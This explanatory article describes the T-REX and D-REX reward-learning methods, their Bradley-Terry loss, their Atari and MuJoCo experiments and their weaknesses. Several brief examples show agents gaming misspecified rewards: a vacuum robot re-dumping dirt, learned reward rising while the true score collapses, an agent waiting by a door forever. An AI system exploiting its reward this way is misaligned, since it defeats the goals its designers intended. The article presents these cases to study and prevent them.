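# T-REX and D-REX: learning a reward function from ranked demonstrations

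## Why imitation usually stops at the demonstrator's level

T-REX and D-REX are two machine learning methods from 2019 that infer what a demonstrator is trying to achieve from recordings of its attempts at a task. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) starts from attempts that somebody has ranked from worst to best. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward EXtrapolation) produces the ranking itself by adding random actions to an imitation of the demonstrator. Both methods produce a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, and a computer agent then learns to collect as much reward as it can. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games, where the agent often did better than every attempt it had learned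 from. Older ways of learning from demonstrations seldom do this because of what they optimize.

### States, policies and returns

A novice playing the Atari game Breakout slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Each brick earns points, and a missed ball costs a life. The *state* is the picture on the screen at a given moment. In practice, it is a stack of four consecutive frames, since a still image does not show which way the ball is moving. Sliding the paddle left or right is an *action*. The novice's habits amount to a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of several actions, in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, sometimes with the actions, from one game.

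The *reward* is a number for each state, here the points just won, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. A novice who scores 32 points before losing the last ball has a return of 32. Many methods also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\right].$$

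Reinforcement learning is the family of algorithms that search for a policy with a high $J$. The agent starts by playing more or less at random, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher returns more likely. After millions of frames the agent may play very well. Reinforcement learning requires a reward but no teacher, and most tasks outside games have no built-in score to use as the reward.

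Writing a reward function by hand is difficult. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver weighs the distance to the next car against speed, the curb, pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to keep changing lanes, and a reward function has to give each of these an exact weight. Abbeel and Ng could drive but did not feel able to specify the weights. They reported that engineers in industry often tweak the reward until the behavior looks right. Even a slightly wrong reward can lead to seriously wrong behavior, because the agent optimizes whatever reward it receives. A vacuum robot that earns a point for each bit of dirt it picks up earns the most reward by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again.

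### Copying the actions

Demonstrations seem to avoid the problem. In behavioral cloning, a programmer records which action the demonstrator took in each state and uses supervised learning to train a policy to choose the same actions. Given recorded pairs $(s_i,a_i)$, training looks for the policy parameters $\phi$ that maximize $\prod_i \pi_\phi(a_i\mid s_i)$, the probability of the demonstrator's actions under the policy. The agent does not have to try out actions while it learns. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, cite a quadrotor that learned this way to fly down a forest trail and a car that learned to steer in traffic from a single front-facing camera.

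Clones tend to drift, however. Suppose the cloned Breakout player reaches the ball a little late and leaves the paddle in a position the novice never visited. The training data contain no example for that position, so the next action is probably worse and leads to a state even less like those in the data. This mismatch between the states in training and the states the agent meets is *covariate shift*, and the survey *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) names it as the reason cloning can be brittle. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, add that cloning tends to work only with large amounts of data, because the errors compound.

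More data corrects the drift but not the novice's bad habits. If the novice always moves too late, the training data mark the late move as the correct answer. A clone may avoid the novice's occasional slips if the novice usually does the right thing in similar states, but it cannot learn a strategy that never appears in the recordings. For example, good Breakout players open a gap in the wall and send the ball through it, so that it bounces around behind the bricks and clears them from above. Nobody did this in the human demonstrations that Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They conclude that, in general, imitation can reach the human's performance but cannot significantly exceed it.

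### Inferring a reward, and ending up in the same place

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from the observed behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). This approach is attractive because a reward can apply in situations the demonstrator never encountered. If the learner worked out that the novice wants to break bricks, it could look for better ways to break them.

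Standard IRL has trouble surpassing the demonstrator because it looks for a reward under which the demonstrations appear optimal or nearly so. Taken alone, this criterion is very weak. *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, points out that every policy is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, so that reward always meets the criterion. Under it, the novice's clumsy game is as good as any other, because every game earns nothing. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, notes that even perfect knowledge of optimal behavior does not single out one reward. IRL algorithms therefore add another rule for choosing among the candidate rewards, but they keep the demonstrator as the standard.

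The algorithm of Abbeel and Ng shows how closely this binds the result. They describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$, such as whether the car has just hit something, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum $w^*\cdot\phi(s)$ with unknown weights. A policy's discounted feature totals, averaged over its trajectories, form a vector $\mu(\pi)$, and its expected return is $w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)$. The algorithm guesses the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the margin falls to some small $\epsilon$. A mixture $\tilde\pi$ of the policies then has feature totals within $\epsilon$ of the expert's totals $\mu_E$, and so

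$$\left|\,w^*\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-w^*\cdot\mu_E\,\right|\le\epsilon .$$

This holds for any true weights of bounded size, even if the algorithm never recovers them. It guarantees that the policy does not do much worse than the demonstrator, which is very useful when the demonstrator is a competent driver. But the bound is on the absolute difference in performance, so the policy cannot do much better either.

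Ho and Ermon proved a more general version for maximum entropy IRL. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced this approach, which seeks a reward function whose near-optimal policy closely mimics the demonstrations. The proof uses the *occupancy measure* $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, which is how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If the reward can be any function and the training objective favors none over another, then IRL followed by reinforcement learning yields a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. A policy's expected return is $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every reward function, including the true one. In this idealized case, the agent therefore performs only as well as the demonstrator.

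Syed and Schapire proved in 2008 that a learner can be guaranteed to beat the demonstrator if it is told in advance which features make a behavior better and which make it worse. Brown and colleagues object that this requires hand-built features and the correct sign for each, which nobody has for raw video frames.

### GAIL, BCO and demonstrations without actions

Ho and Ermon turned their result into an algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which skips the separate reward-learning stage. It alternates between training two neural networks. A discriminator learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and the policy learns, by reinforcement learning, to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Once the discriminator can do no better than chance, the policy has matched the demonstrator and has nothing further to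 gain. In 2016 experiments with expert data, GAIL reached at least 70% of expert performance in nearly every setting across nine simulated control tasks. On a humanoid robot it matched the expert, while cloning stayed at or below 60%.

GAIL and ordinary cloning both need the demonstrator's actions, which often go unrecorded. A YouTube tutorial, for example, shows what happens but not the muscle commands or motor signals behind it. Learning from such state-only trajectories is called *imitation from observation*. Torabi and colleagues adapted cloning to this setting with a method called behavioral cloning from observation (BCO). The agent first acts at random and records each action along with the states before and after it. It uses these records to train an inverse dynamics model, which estimates $P(a\mid s_t,s_{t+1})$, the probability of each action given two consecutive states. The model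 then fills in the most likely action at every step of the demonstration, and cloning proceeds as usual. In Breakout, if the paddle is further left in the second frame, the model infers a move to the left.

T-REX also needs only the states, but D-REX needs actions because it begins by cloning the demonstrator, as the blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* observes.

Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with two baselines, BCO and GAIL. Their main Breakout demonstrations came from a partly trained reinforcement learning agent that stood in for a novice, with an average score of 14.5 and a best score of 32. BCO learned from these same demonstrations and scored 13, about what we would expect from the argument above. GAIL scored only 0.28, even though it had access to the actions and to ten trajectories from the policy that produced the best demonstration. But GAIL failed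 to learn a good policy on any of the eight Atari games, so its Breakout score is little evidence of a ceiling at the demonstrator's level. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, GAIL traveled 8.09 units, while the best demonstration in the weakest set traveled 3.70. This can happen because these methods try to match the demonstrator, and a policy that fails to match it occasionally does better.

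### Comparing clips while the agent trains

People can often recognize a good performance that they could not give themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that relies on this and uses no demonstrations. The agent acts and trains on the current learned reward. At the same time, a person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behavior and picks the better clip in each pair, while a neural network updates the reward to fit all the choices so far. The larger the difference in total learned reward between two clips, the higher the predicted probability that the person prefers the clip with the higher total.

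Human judges typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment with them required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. Training on about 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the researchers taught the Hopper robot to do repeated backflips, a behavior with no obvious reward function. Results were weaker on Atari games. On Breakout, an agent trained on comparisons that a program generated from the true score reached about 20 points, or 50 with enough labels, but never matched an agent trained on the score itself. The approach later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind ChatGPT, according to Outcome School's *What is Deep RL from Human Preferences?*

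Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with learning from preferences. Their agent first imitates a human player, which gets it to parts of a game that random play would never reach, and then improves using a reward learned from comparisons of its own clips. In most runs, a program that read the game score replaced the human judge, and the full schedule used 6,800 labels. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, and in Pong and Enduro the agent became better than the human. But the demonstrator's limits can still hold the agent back. In one variation, the researchers generated extra labels automatically by pairing early clips of the agent with clips from the demonstrations and always marking the demonstration as better. This helped in games that are hard to explore but hurt in Breakout, because the human players had never sent the ball behind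 the wall.

Both projects kept collecting new judgments while the agent trained, and training could fail without them. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced endless volleys. When Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on finished, frozen reward models, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

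### A reward that explains the ranking

T-REX gives up that safeguard, because Brown and colleagues collect all the judgments beforehand, as a ranking of a small set of demonstrations, and nobody supervises the agent afterwards. In their words, standard IRL seeks a reward that *justifies* the demonstrations, whereas T-REX seeks one that *explains* the ranking. The learned reward has to give a better attempt a higher total than a worse one, but it doesn't have to make any attempt look good in absolute terms. A single pair of unequally ranked attempts is enough to rule out the all-zero reward, since that reward gives both the same total.

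Ranking demonstrations takes little human effort. Twelve demonstrations contain $12\cdot 11/2=66$ pairs, while the runs by Ibarz and colleagues that the T-REX paper uses for comparison needed 3,400 labels. On Breakout, those runs started from a best demonstration of 79 points and reached 85, while T-REX started from 32 and reached 221. According to the T-REX paper, T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and the method of Ibarz and colleagues did so in three of nine. This comparison somewhat favors T-REX, because their demonstrations were on average 38 times better and so much harder to beat. Of the seven games that both methods played, T-REX scored higher on Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest and lower on Beam Rider, Enduro, Hero and Pong.

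Suppose the novice plays three games of Breakout and scores 5, 14 and 32. Cloning would reproduce some blend of the three, and standard IRL would fit a reward that makes all of them seem well played. A method that uses the ranking instead fits a reward that increases from each game to the next. The number of missing bricks is a plausible basis for that reward. Because such a reward keeps rising beyond anything the novice achieved, an agent trained on it could outscore the novice, provided the network has learned to track the bricks and not something else that happened to change along with them.

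## How a ranking becomes a reward function

T-REX receives only the recordings of the novice's three Breakout games and their order from worst to best, not their scores. Anyone who can judge the games can supply the order, by comparing them two at a time or by rating each one on a scale. Even if the judge ranks them by score, the main work remains because, as Brown and colleagues point out, T-REX still has to infer *why* some trajectories are better than others.

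Write the trajectories from worst to best as $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m$, and let $\tau_i\prec\tau_j$ mean that $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$. The learned reward is a neural network $\hat r_\theta$ that takes in a state $s$ and puts out a single number $\hat r_\theta(s)$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and the hat distinguishes the learned reward from the true reward $r$. Adding up the network's outputs along a trajectory gives its predicted return,

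$$\hat J_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}\hat r_\theta(s).$$

Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)<\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)$ whenever $\tau_i\prec\tau_j$. In practice, T-REX mostly compares snippets, which are short stretches of equal length from two different trajectories, and ranks them in the same order as those trajectories. The formulas are the same for snippets and full trajectories, so $\tau$ can stand for either.

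### From two totals to a probability

A bare inequality is hard to train on because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't affect whether it holds. T-REX therefore turns the two totals into a probability, which changes smoothly with the weights.

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Suppose tasters compare wines two at a time. A statistician can then find the strengths that best fit their choices and rank all the wines. T-REX uses the exponential of the predicted return as the strength:

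$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}=\sigma\big(\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)-\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)\big),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference $d$ between the two totals. If $d=0$, the probability is one half, and each unit increase in $d$ multiplies the odds by $e\approx2.72$. Christiano and colleagues, who used the same formula for their clips, compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one will beat the other.

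In the wine tasting, the statistician fits a separate strength for each wine, so the strengths of twelve wines give no information about a thirteenth. T-REX instead learns one function of the state and computes every trajectory's strength from it. It can therefore score trajectories nobody has ranked, which it must do to extrapolate beyond the demonstrations.

The formula also assumes that a ranking depends only on the total reward inside the two recordings. It has no discounting, so a brick broken early counts as much as one broken late. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people don't judge short clips this way. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The speeding car has the higher total, but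 most viewers would presumably prefer the escape. Their alternative model uses regret, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones, and it predicted people's choices better in a small delivery game.

This objection is weaker for a ranking of whole games. Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and actions have deterministic outcomes. But T-REX labels each snippet by the rank of the whole game it came from, so a snippet of a car heading for the wall ranks low if the whole drive went badly. The learned reward may therefore reflect how promising a state is more than what the demonstrator earned in it. In Breakout, the true reward is the points just won and returns to zero on the next frame, whereas a reward that tracks the missing bricks stays high for the rest of the game.

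### The loss, with numbers

Training needs a measure of how wrong the probabilities are. T-REX uses *cross-entropy*, the standard measure for classifiers, which charges each pair the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct order. Over all the pairs,

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\ln\frac{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}.$$

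*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* explains the loss as classification with two classes, "$\tau_i$ is better" and "$\tau_j$ is better". The label is $[0,1]$, the prediction is $[1-P,\,P]$, and the cross-entropy between them reduces to $-\ln P$. For a tie, the label would be $[0.5,\,0.5]$, and the loss would be lowest when the two totals are equal.

Take two snippets of three frames each. The network assigns rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 to the frames of the worse one, a total of 0.6, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 to those of the better one, a total of 1.5. The probability of the correct order is

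$$P=\frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{0.6}+e^{1.5}}=\frac{4.482}{1.822+4.482}\approx0.711,$$

and the loss is $-\ln 0.711\approx0.341$. With the label reversed, the same rewards would give a loss of about 1.241.

A reward of zero everywhere gives both snippets a total of 0, so the predicted probability that either one ranks higher is one half, and the loss is $\ln2\approx0.693$. For any strictly ordered pair, a reward that ranks the two snippets correctly has a lower loss.

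Doubling every reward in the example raises the difference from 0.9 to 1.8 and lowers the loss to 0.153 without changing the order of the snippets. If the network can order every pair correctly, scaling up the rewards always lowers the loss further, though never to zero. The absolute size of the rewards therefore carries little meaning. Some versions of the model multiply the returns by a parameter $\beta$ that expresses confidence in the labels, which has the same effect as rescaling the reward.

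Conflicting labels do set a scale. If snippets of one kind beat snippets of another kind in 80% of their pairings, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(d)=0.8$, so $d=\ln4\approx1.39$. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons with exactly this kind of noise reveal more about a reward than error-free comparisons do, because the error rate shows how close two returns are. T-REX can't fully use this information because, when the ranking is accurate, the conflicts come from cutting good and bad games into snippets. The differences in learned reward therefore partly measure how reliably a kind of state indicates a better game.

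The loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the network scores the lower-ranked snippet 10 points above the other, that pair adds about 10 to the loss, as much as 29 pairs like the one in the example. Christiano and colleagues limited this penalty by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. The probability of any answer then never falls below 0.05, so no pair can add more than about 3. The T-REX loss has no such term, so a mislabeled pair can strongly influence the weights.

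### Which frames get the credit

A label applies to a whole snippet, but the network has to give a reward to each frame. The gradient of the loss shows how training gets from one to the other. For a single pair the loss is $\ell=-\ln\sigma(d)=\ln(1+e^{-d})$, and its derivative with respect to the difference is

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial d}=-\frac{e^{-d}}{1+e^{-d}}=-(1-P).$$

Each frame of the better snippet adds its reward to $d$, and each frame of the worse one subtracts its reward. Hence

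$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\hat r_\theta(s)}=\begin{cases}-(1-P) & \text{for each frame } s \text{ of the better snippet,}\\ +(1-P) & \text{for each frame } s \text{ of the worse snippet.}\end{cases}$$

Training moves against the gradient. In the example, it pushes the rewards of all three frames in the better snippet up and those of all three frames in the worse snippet down, each with the same strength, $1-0.711\approx0.289$. This strength doesn't depend on whether a frame's current reward is 0.6 or 0.4, or on whether the novice broke a brick or waited for the ball in that frame.

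Suppose the six rewards could change independently and each training step moved them by 0.1 times the push. After one step, the rewards would be 0.529, 0.429 and 0.629 for the better frames, and 0.171, 0.071 and 0.271 for the worse ones. The difference would grow from 0.9 to 1.073, the loss would fall to 0.294, and the next push would weaken to about 0.255. Pairs ranked correctly by a wide margin therefore have almost no further influence, while a pair ranked wrongly by a wide margin gets a push close to 1.

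With free numbers, the network would never find out which frame mattered. But its rewards all depend on the same weights, so pushing up one frame also pushes up every frame that looks similar to the network. The clearest case is a reward that is a weighted sum of features, $\hat r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. If $\Phi(\tau)$ is the total of the features over a snippet, the gradient is

$$\nabla_w\,\ell=-(1-P)\,\big(\Phi(\tau_j)-\Phi(\tau_i)\big).$$

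A feature gains weight when the better snippet contains more of it and loses weight when the worse one does. Suppose the Breakout network has two features, the number of missing bricks and whether the paddle is in the left half of the screen, and both weights start at zero, so that $1-P=0.5$. In one pair, the missing-brick counts summed over three frames are 61 for the better snippet and 13 for the worse, and the paddle is on the left in every frame of the better snippet and none of the worse. In a second pair, the brick totals are 54 and 19, and the paddle is on the left in every frame of the worse snippet and none of the better. The change in the brick weight is proportional to $0.5\cdot48+0.5\cdot35=41.5$, and the change in the paddle weight is proportional to $0.5\cdot3-0.5\cdot3=0$.

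Neither pair alone could have separated the two features, because the first pair also favored keeping the paddle left. The network can learn which frames matter only from patterns across many pairs, as irrelevant details appear in both higher-ranked and lower-ranked demonstrations and their effects cancel out. This works only if the pairs vary enough. If a detail always accompanies better play, the network gives it weight just as it does the real cause, because nothing in the loss distinguishes the two.

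Longer recordings make it harder to assign credit. If a brick breaks in one frame of a thousand-frame trajectory, the training signal on that frame's predicted reward is the same as on each of the other 999. Despite this, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares full trajectories, because labels computed from a short clip's total reward tend not to match human judgments. T-REX's snippets have fewer frames per label, but their labels are less reliable, since a good game contains dull stretches and a bad game may contain a brilliant one.

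### The constant that cancels

Equal lengths have a side effect. Add a constant $c$ to the reward of every state. The total of a snippet with $L$ frames then rises by $cL$, and for two snippets of the same length

$$\big(\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)+cL\big)-\big(\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)+cL\big)=\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)-\hat J_\theta(\tau_i).$$

Adding the same number to both snippets' total rewards doesn't change the difference between them, so the probability, the loss and the gradient stay the same too. The loss pushes one snippet's total up as strongly as it pushes the other's down, so the ranking doesn't change the overall level of the reward. If the last layer of the network adds the same number to every output, that number keeps its initial value unless some other part of the training changes it.

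When every attempt lasts the same number of steps $T$, the constant doesn't change which policy is best, because it adds $cT$ to the return of every policy. But when the agent has some control over how long it plays, the constant can give a bad policy the highest return.

In a hypothetical game, a character starts far from a door. One step takes it near the door, where it can stay indefinitely or step through and end the game. The designer wants it to leave quickly. A worse snippet shows the character far, far and near; a better one shows it far, near and near. If the learned reward is $-2$ for a far frame and $-1$ for a near one, the totals are $-5$ and $-4$, the difference is 1 and the loss is 0.313. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the difference or the loss, because the snippets have the same number of frames.

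| Constant added | Reward far from / near the door | Loss on the pair | Return for leaving at once | Return after 100 extra steps near the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 / −1 | 0.313 | −3 | −103 |
| 1 | −1 / 0 | 0.313 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 / 2 | 0.313 | 3 | 203 |

With no constant, the best policy is to walk straight out. With a constant of 1, waiting makes no difference, and with a constant of 3, the best policy is never to leave. All three rewards fit the ranking equally well. Knox and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent loses 1 point for each step on its way to a goal. If the reward per step is $+1$ instead, every optimal policy avoids the goal. In their experiments on small grid worlds where episodes could end early, learning with the standard model failed catastrophically until they dealt with this problem, whether the preferences came from people or from a program.

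Atari games vary in length too, but the damage is often hidden. In Breakout, the player can prolong the game only by returning the ball, which also breaks bricks, so an agent trained only to keep playing would score fairly well. A high score in a game that rewards survival is therefore weaker evidence of a good learned reward than it seems. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test tasks for reward learning, isolates the effect of episode length with a task in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every step earns $+1$ in one version of the task and $-1$ in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in bias toward long episodes excels in the first and fails in the second.

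The bias may not have suited Pong, where the T-REX reward favored long games without a clear win or loss. Brown and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to poor demonstrations. But a positive offset would favor the same behavior, and a rescaling step before policy training did make all of the Atari agents' rewards positive.

Robotics engineers use the offset on purpose. The reward in *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to move using human motion, includes a positive constant at each time step to discourage episodes from ending early. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how strong such a constant can be. The reward for a simulated body with muscles was $1-f$, where $f$ penalizes effort. The body trained on this reward survived at least as long as one trained for survival alone, so the 1 already gave it enough incentive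 to survive.

There are several ways to remove the ambiguity. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments. When their simulated robots fell over, they received a penalty instead of starting afresh, and their Atari agents got no signal that a game had ended. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) instead add zero-reward steps after the end of an episode. If $k$ of the $L$ steps in one snippet lie beyond the end, the constant adds only $c(L-k)$ to that snippet's total and no longer cancels. They also found that the harm from errors in the learned function depends on the largest total reward the agent can collect on a loop, a path that returns to its starting state. Waiting by the door is a one-step loop, and its total becomes positive once the constant exceeds 1.

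Comparing whole trajectories of different lengths also distinguishes between rewards that differ by a constant, though it can favor the wrong one. The constant adds $c(L_j-L_i)$ to the difference in total reward. If the better games last longer, as they usually do in Breakout, training pushes the constant up, and a reward of 1 for every frame would explain the ranking by itself. Dividing each total by the trajectory's length prevents this but makes the constant cancel again. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited noisy comparisons between fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible step. Unlike comparisons between snippets of equal length, these include a single step against an empty fragment, whose return is zero by definition. How often the step wins shows the sign and size of its reward.

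### Why this stage needs no environment

Each calculation so far needs only the recordings and their order. Brown and colleagues describe reward learning from a ranking as a binary classification problem, in which the input is a pair of snippets and the label indicates the better one. Ordinary supervised learning can then train the reward function. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, frames the task the same way, and *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) still presents the same probability formula and cross-entropy loss as the standard approach.

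Classical IRL can't work from recordings alone, because it has to compare what the demonstrator did with what the demonstrator could have done. Bayesian IRL, which weighs many candidate rewards by how well they account for the demonstrations, shows why. It assumes that the demonstrator picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}},$$

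where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return for taking action $a$ and playing as well as possible from then on, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions $b$. Suppose the novice moves the paddle left. To find out how likely this move was under a candidate reward, the algorithm has to know what perfect play would earn after moving left, after moving right and after staying put. That means solving the whole game for this one candidate, and then again for the next. In games with visual input, each solution can take hours or days of reinforcement learning.

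With a ranking, there is no need to run reinforcement learning for each candidate reward, because the snippets being compared are already recorded. To test a candidate, T-REX adds up its values along two snippets and checks which total is larger. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) shows how much time this saves. Its method, Bayesian REX, trains a network to extract features from the game images, then freezes everything except the weights of the last layer. It computes the feature totals of each demonstration only once, after which testing a new reward takes little more than a few multiplications. Bayesian REX drew 100,000 plausible reward functions for an Atari game in five minutes on a laptop. Testing that many with an hour of reinforcement learning each would take more than eleven years.

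The inner loop of classical IRL is useful, however, because it trains a policy for each candidate reward and so exposes rewards that lead to absurd behavior. In the game with the door, one such reward would produce a character that waits by the door forever. The demonstrator walks out instead, so the algorithm would discard that reward. T-REX assigns it a loss of 0.313, the same as the reward that sends the character straight through the door, and the difference appears only when an agent starts to play.

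## Learning the reward from raw images

In the Breakout example above, the reward network was given a count of the missing bricks. In the 2019 Atari experiments, it received only pixels, so the network also had to learn which patterns on the screen separate good games from bad ones. Learning this takes thousands of examples, but 12 ranked games contain only 66 pairs.

### Cutting 6,000 examples out of 12 games

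Brown and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on each Atari game with the true score as its reward, saved copies of it during training, and recorded one full game played by each of 12 copies. The copies were usually saved 50 training updates apart, but only 5 apart in Seaquest, a submarine game that the agent learned quickly. In Enduro, a car racing game, the agent earned no points for the first 3,000 steps of training, so the first recorded copy comes from step 3,100.

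For every title except Enduro, Brown and colleagues made 6,000 training examples, each a pair of snippets from two randomly chosen games, or about 91 for each pair of games. Each snippet contains 50 to 100 observations, and each observation is a stack of four frames. At 15 observations per second, the rate Christiano and colleagues used, a snippet covers roughly three to seven seconds of play.

Some of the labels are wrong because each snippet inherits the rank of its whole game. Training still works if these errors are scattered and the correct labels outnumber them. A harder problem is that all 6,000 examples come from the same 12 recordings. If the better games share some irrelevant pattern, cutting more snippets from them won't remove it.

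A label can be wrong when the snippet from the worse game comes from late in that game and the snippet from the better game comes from near the opening. Suppose that each brick is worth one point and that two games of equal length lose bricks at a steady pace, 14 in the worse game and 32 in the better. If both snippets start at random moments, the one from the worse game shows more missing bricks about 22% of the time. Each of these examples pushes the reward for missing bricks down. T-REX therefore picks the snippet from the worse game first and requires the snippet from the better game to start at the same time step or later. In this idealized case, every label then agrees with the brick count. Brown and colleagues report that the rule worked better than random pairing, and they suggest that it also encourages rewards that keep rising as the player makes progress.

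However, because this rule never lets the better snippet start earlier, a reward that increases with elapsed time would put almost every training example in the right order, regardless of how well anyone played. This does little harm in Breakout, where the screen shows the passage of time mainly through broken bricks, but it would be a serious problem in a game with a timer on the screen.

In Enduro, agents scored no points when trained on a reward learned from short snippets, probably because a few seconds of driving look much the same in a good race and a bad one. Brown and colleagues instead compared 2,000 pairs of whole games. To shorten each game, they dropped up to five frames from the start and then kept only every third, fourth, fifth or sixth frame, choosing the spacing at random for each pair.

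### Four frames in, one number out

The reward network is small by the standards of image recognition. It takes a stack of four grayscale frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness scaled to between 0 and 1. Its first four layers are *convolutional*, which means they slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge or a gap. The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter that detects a gap on the left side of the Breakout wall also detects one on the right.

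The filters in the four successive layers measure 7×7, 5×5, 3×3 and 3×3 pixels and move 3, 2, 1 and 1 positions at a time. Without padding at the edges, the picture shrinks from 84×84 to 26×26, 11×11, 9×9 and finally 7×7. Each layer has 16 filters, so the last one outputs $7\cdot7\cdot16=784$ numbers. A layer of 64 units combines these, and a final unit turns the 64 results into one number, the reward for that observation. The whole network has about 64,500 adjustable weights, more than three quarters of which connect the 784 numbers to the 64 units.

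The design originated with Christiano and colleagues, and T-REX took it from Ibarz and colleagues, who also tried giving the network the player's actions and starting from pretrained convolutional layers. Neither change significantly improved the results. Both earlier projects added measures against overfitting, such as random noise on the input. According to Brown and colleagues, the many pairwise constraints do much to prevent overfitting, since a reward that fits one pair by accident will probably violate others.

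Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced D-REX in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They kept almost the same network but doubled the number of filters in the first layer. Because they could generate as many ranked games as they liked, they trained on 40,000 pairs of snippets. They also set aside a fifth of the pairs and ended training when the error on those pairs stopped falling. This guards against memorizing particular snippets, but it can't reveal whether the learned reward depends on elapsed time, because the pairs they set aside follow the same ordering rule.

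In the simulated robot experiments, which used the physics simulator MuJoCo, the reward network received a state vector, a list of numbers describing the robot's position and motion, instead of an image. T-REX used five separate networks, each with three fully connected layers of 256 units, trained them on 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets, and averaged their outputs. The robot results are therefore evidence about learning from rankings, but they don't test whether the method can learn from pixels.

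### What the masks hide

The Atari images were not entirely raw. Brown and colleagues covered the score and the number of remaining lives in every game before the frames reached the reward network. Otherwise, they explain, the network might learn only to recognize how many digits the score has. They also covered several other displays:

- in Beam Rider, a space shooter, the sector number and the number of enemy ships left;
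- in Enduro, the bottom half of the dashboard, which shows the car's position in the race;
- in Seaquest, the oxygen meter and the number of divers found;
- in Hero, a maze game, the power level and the inventory.

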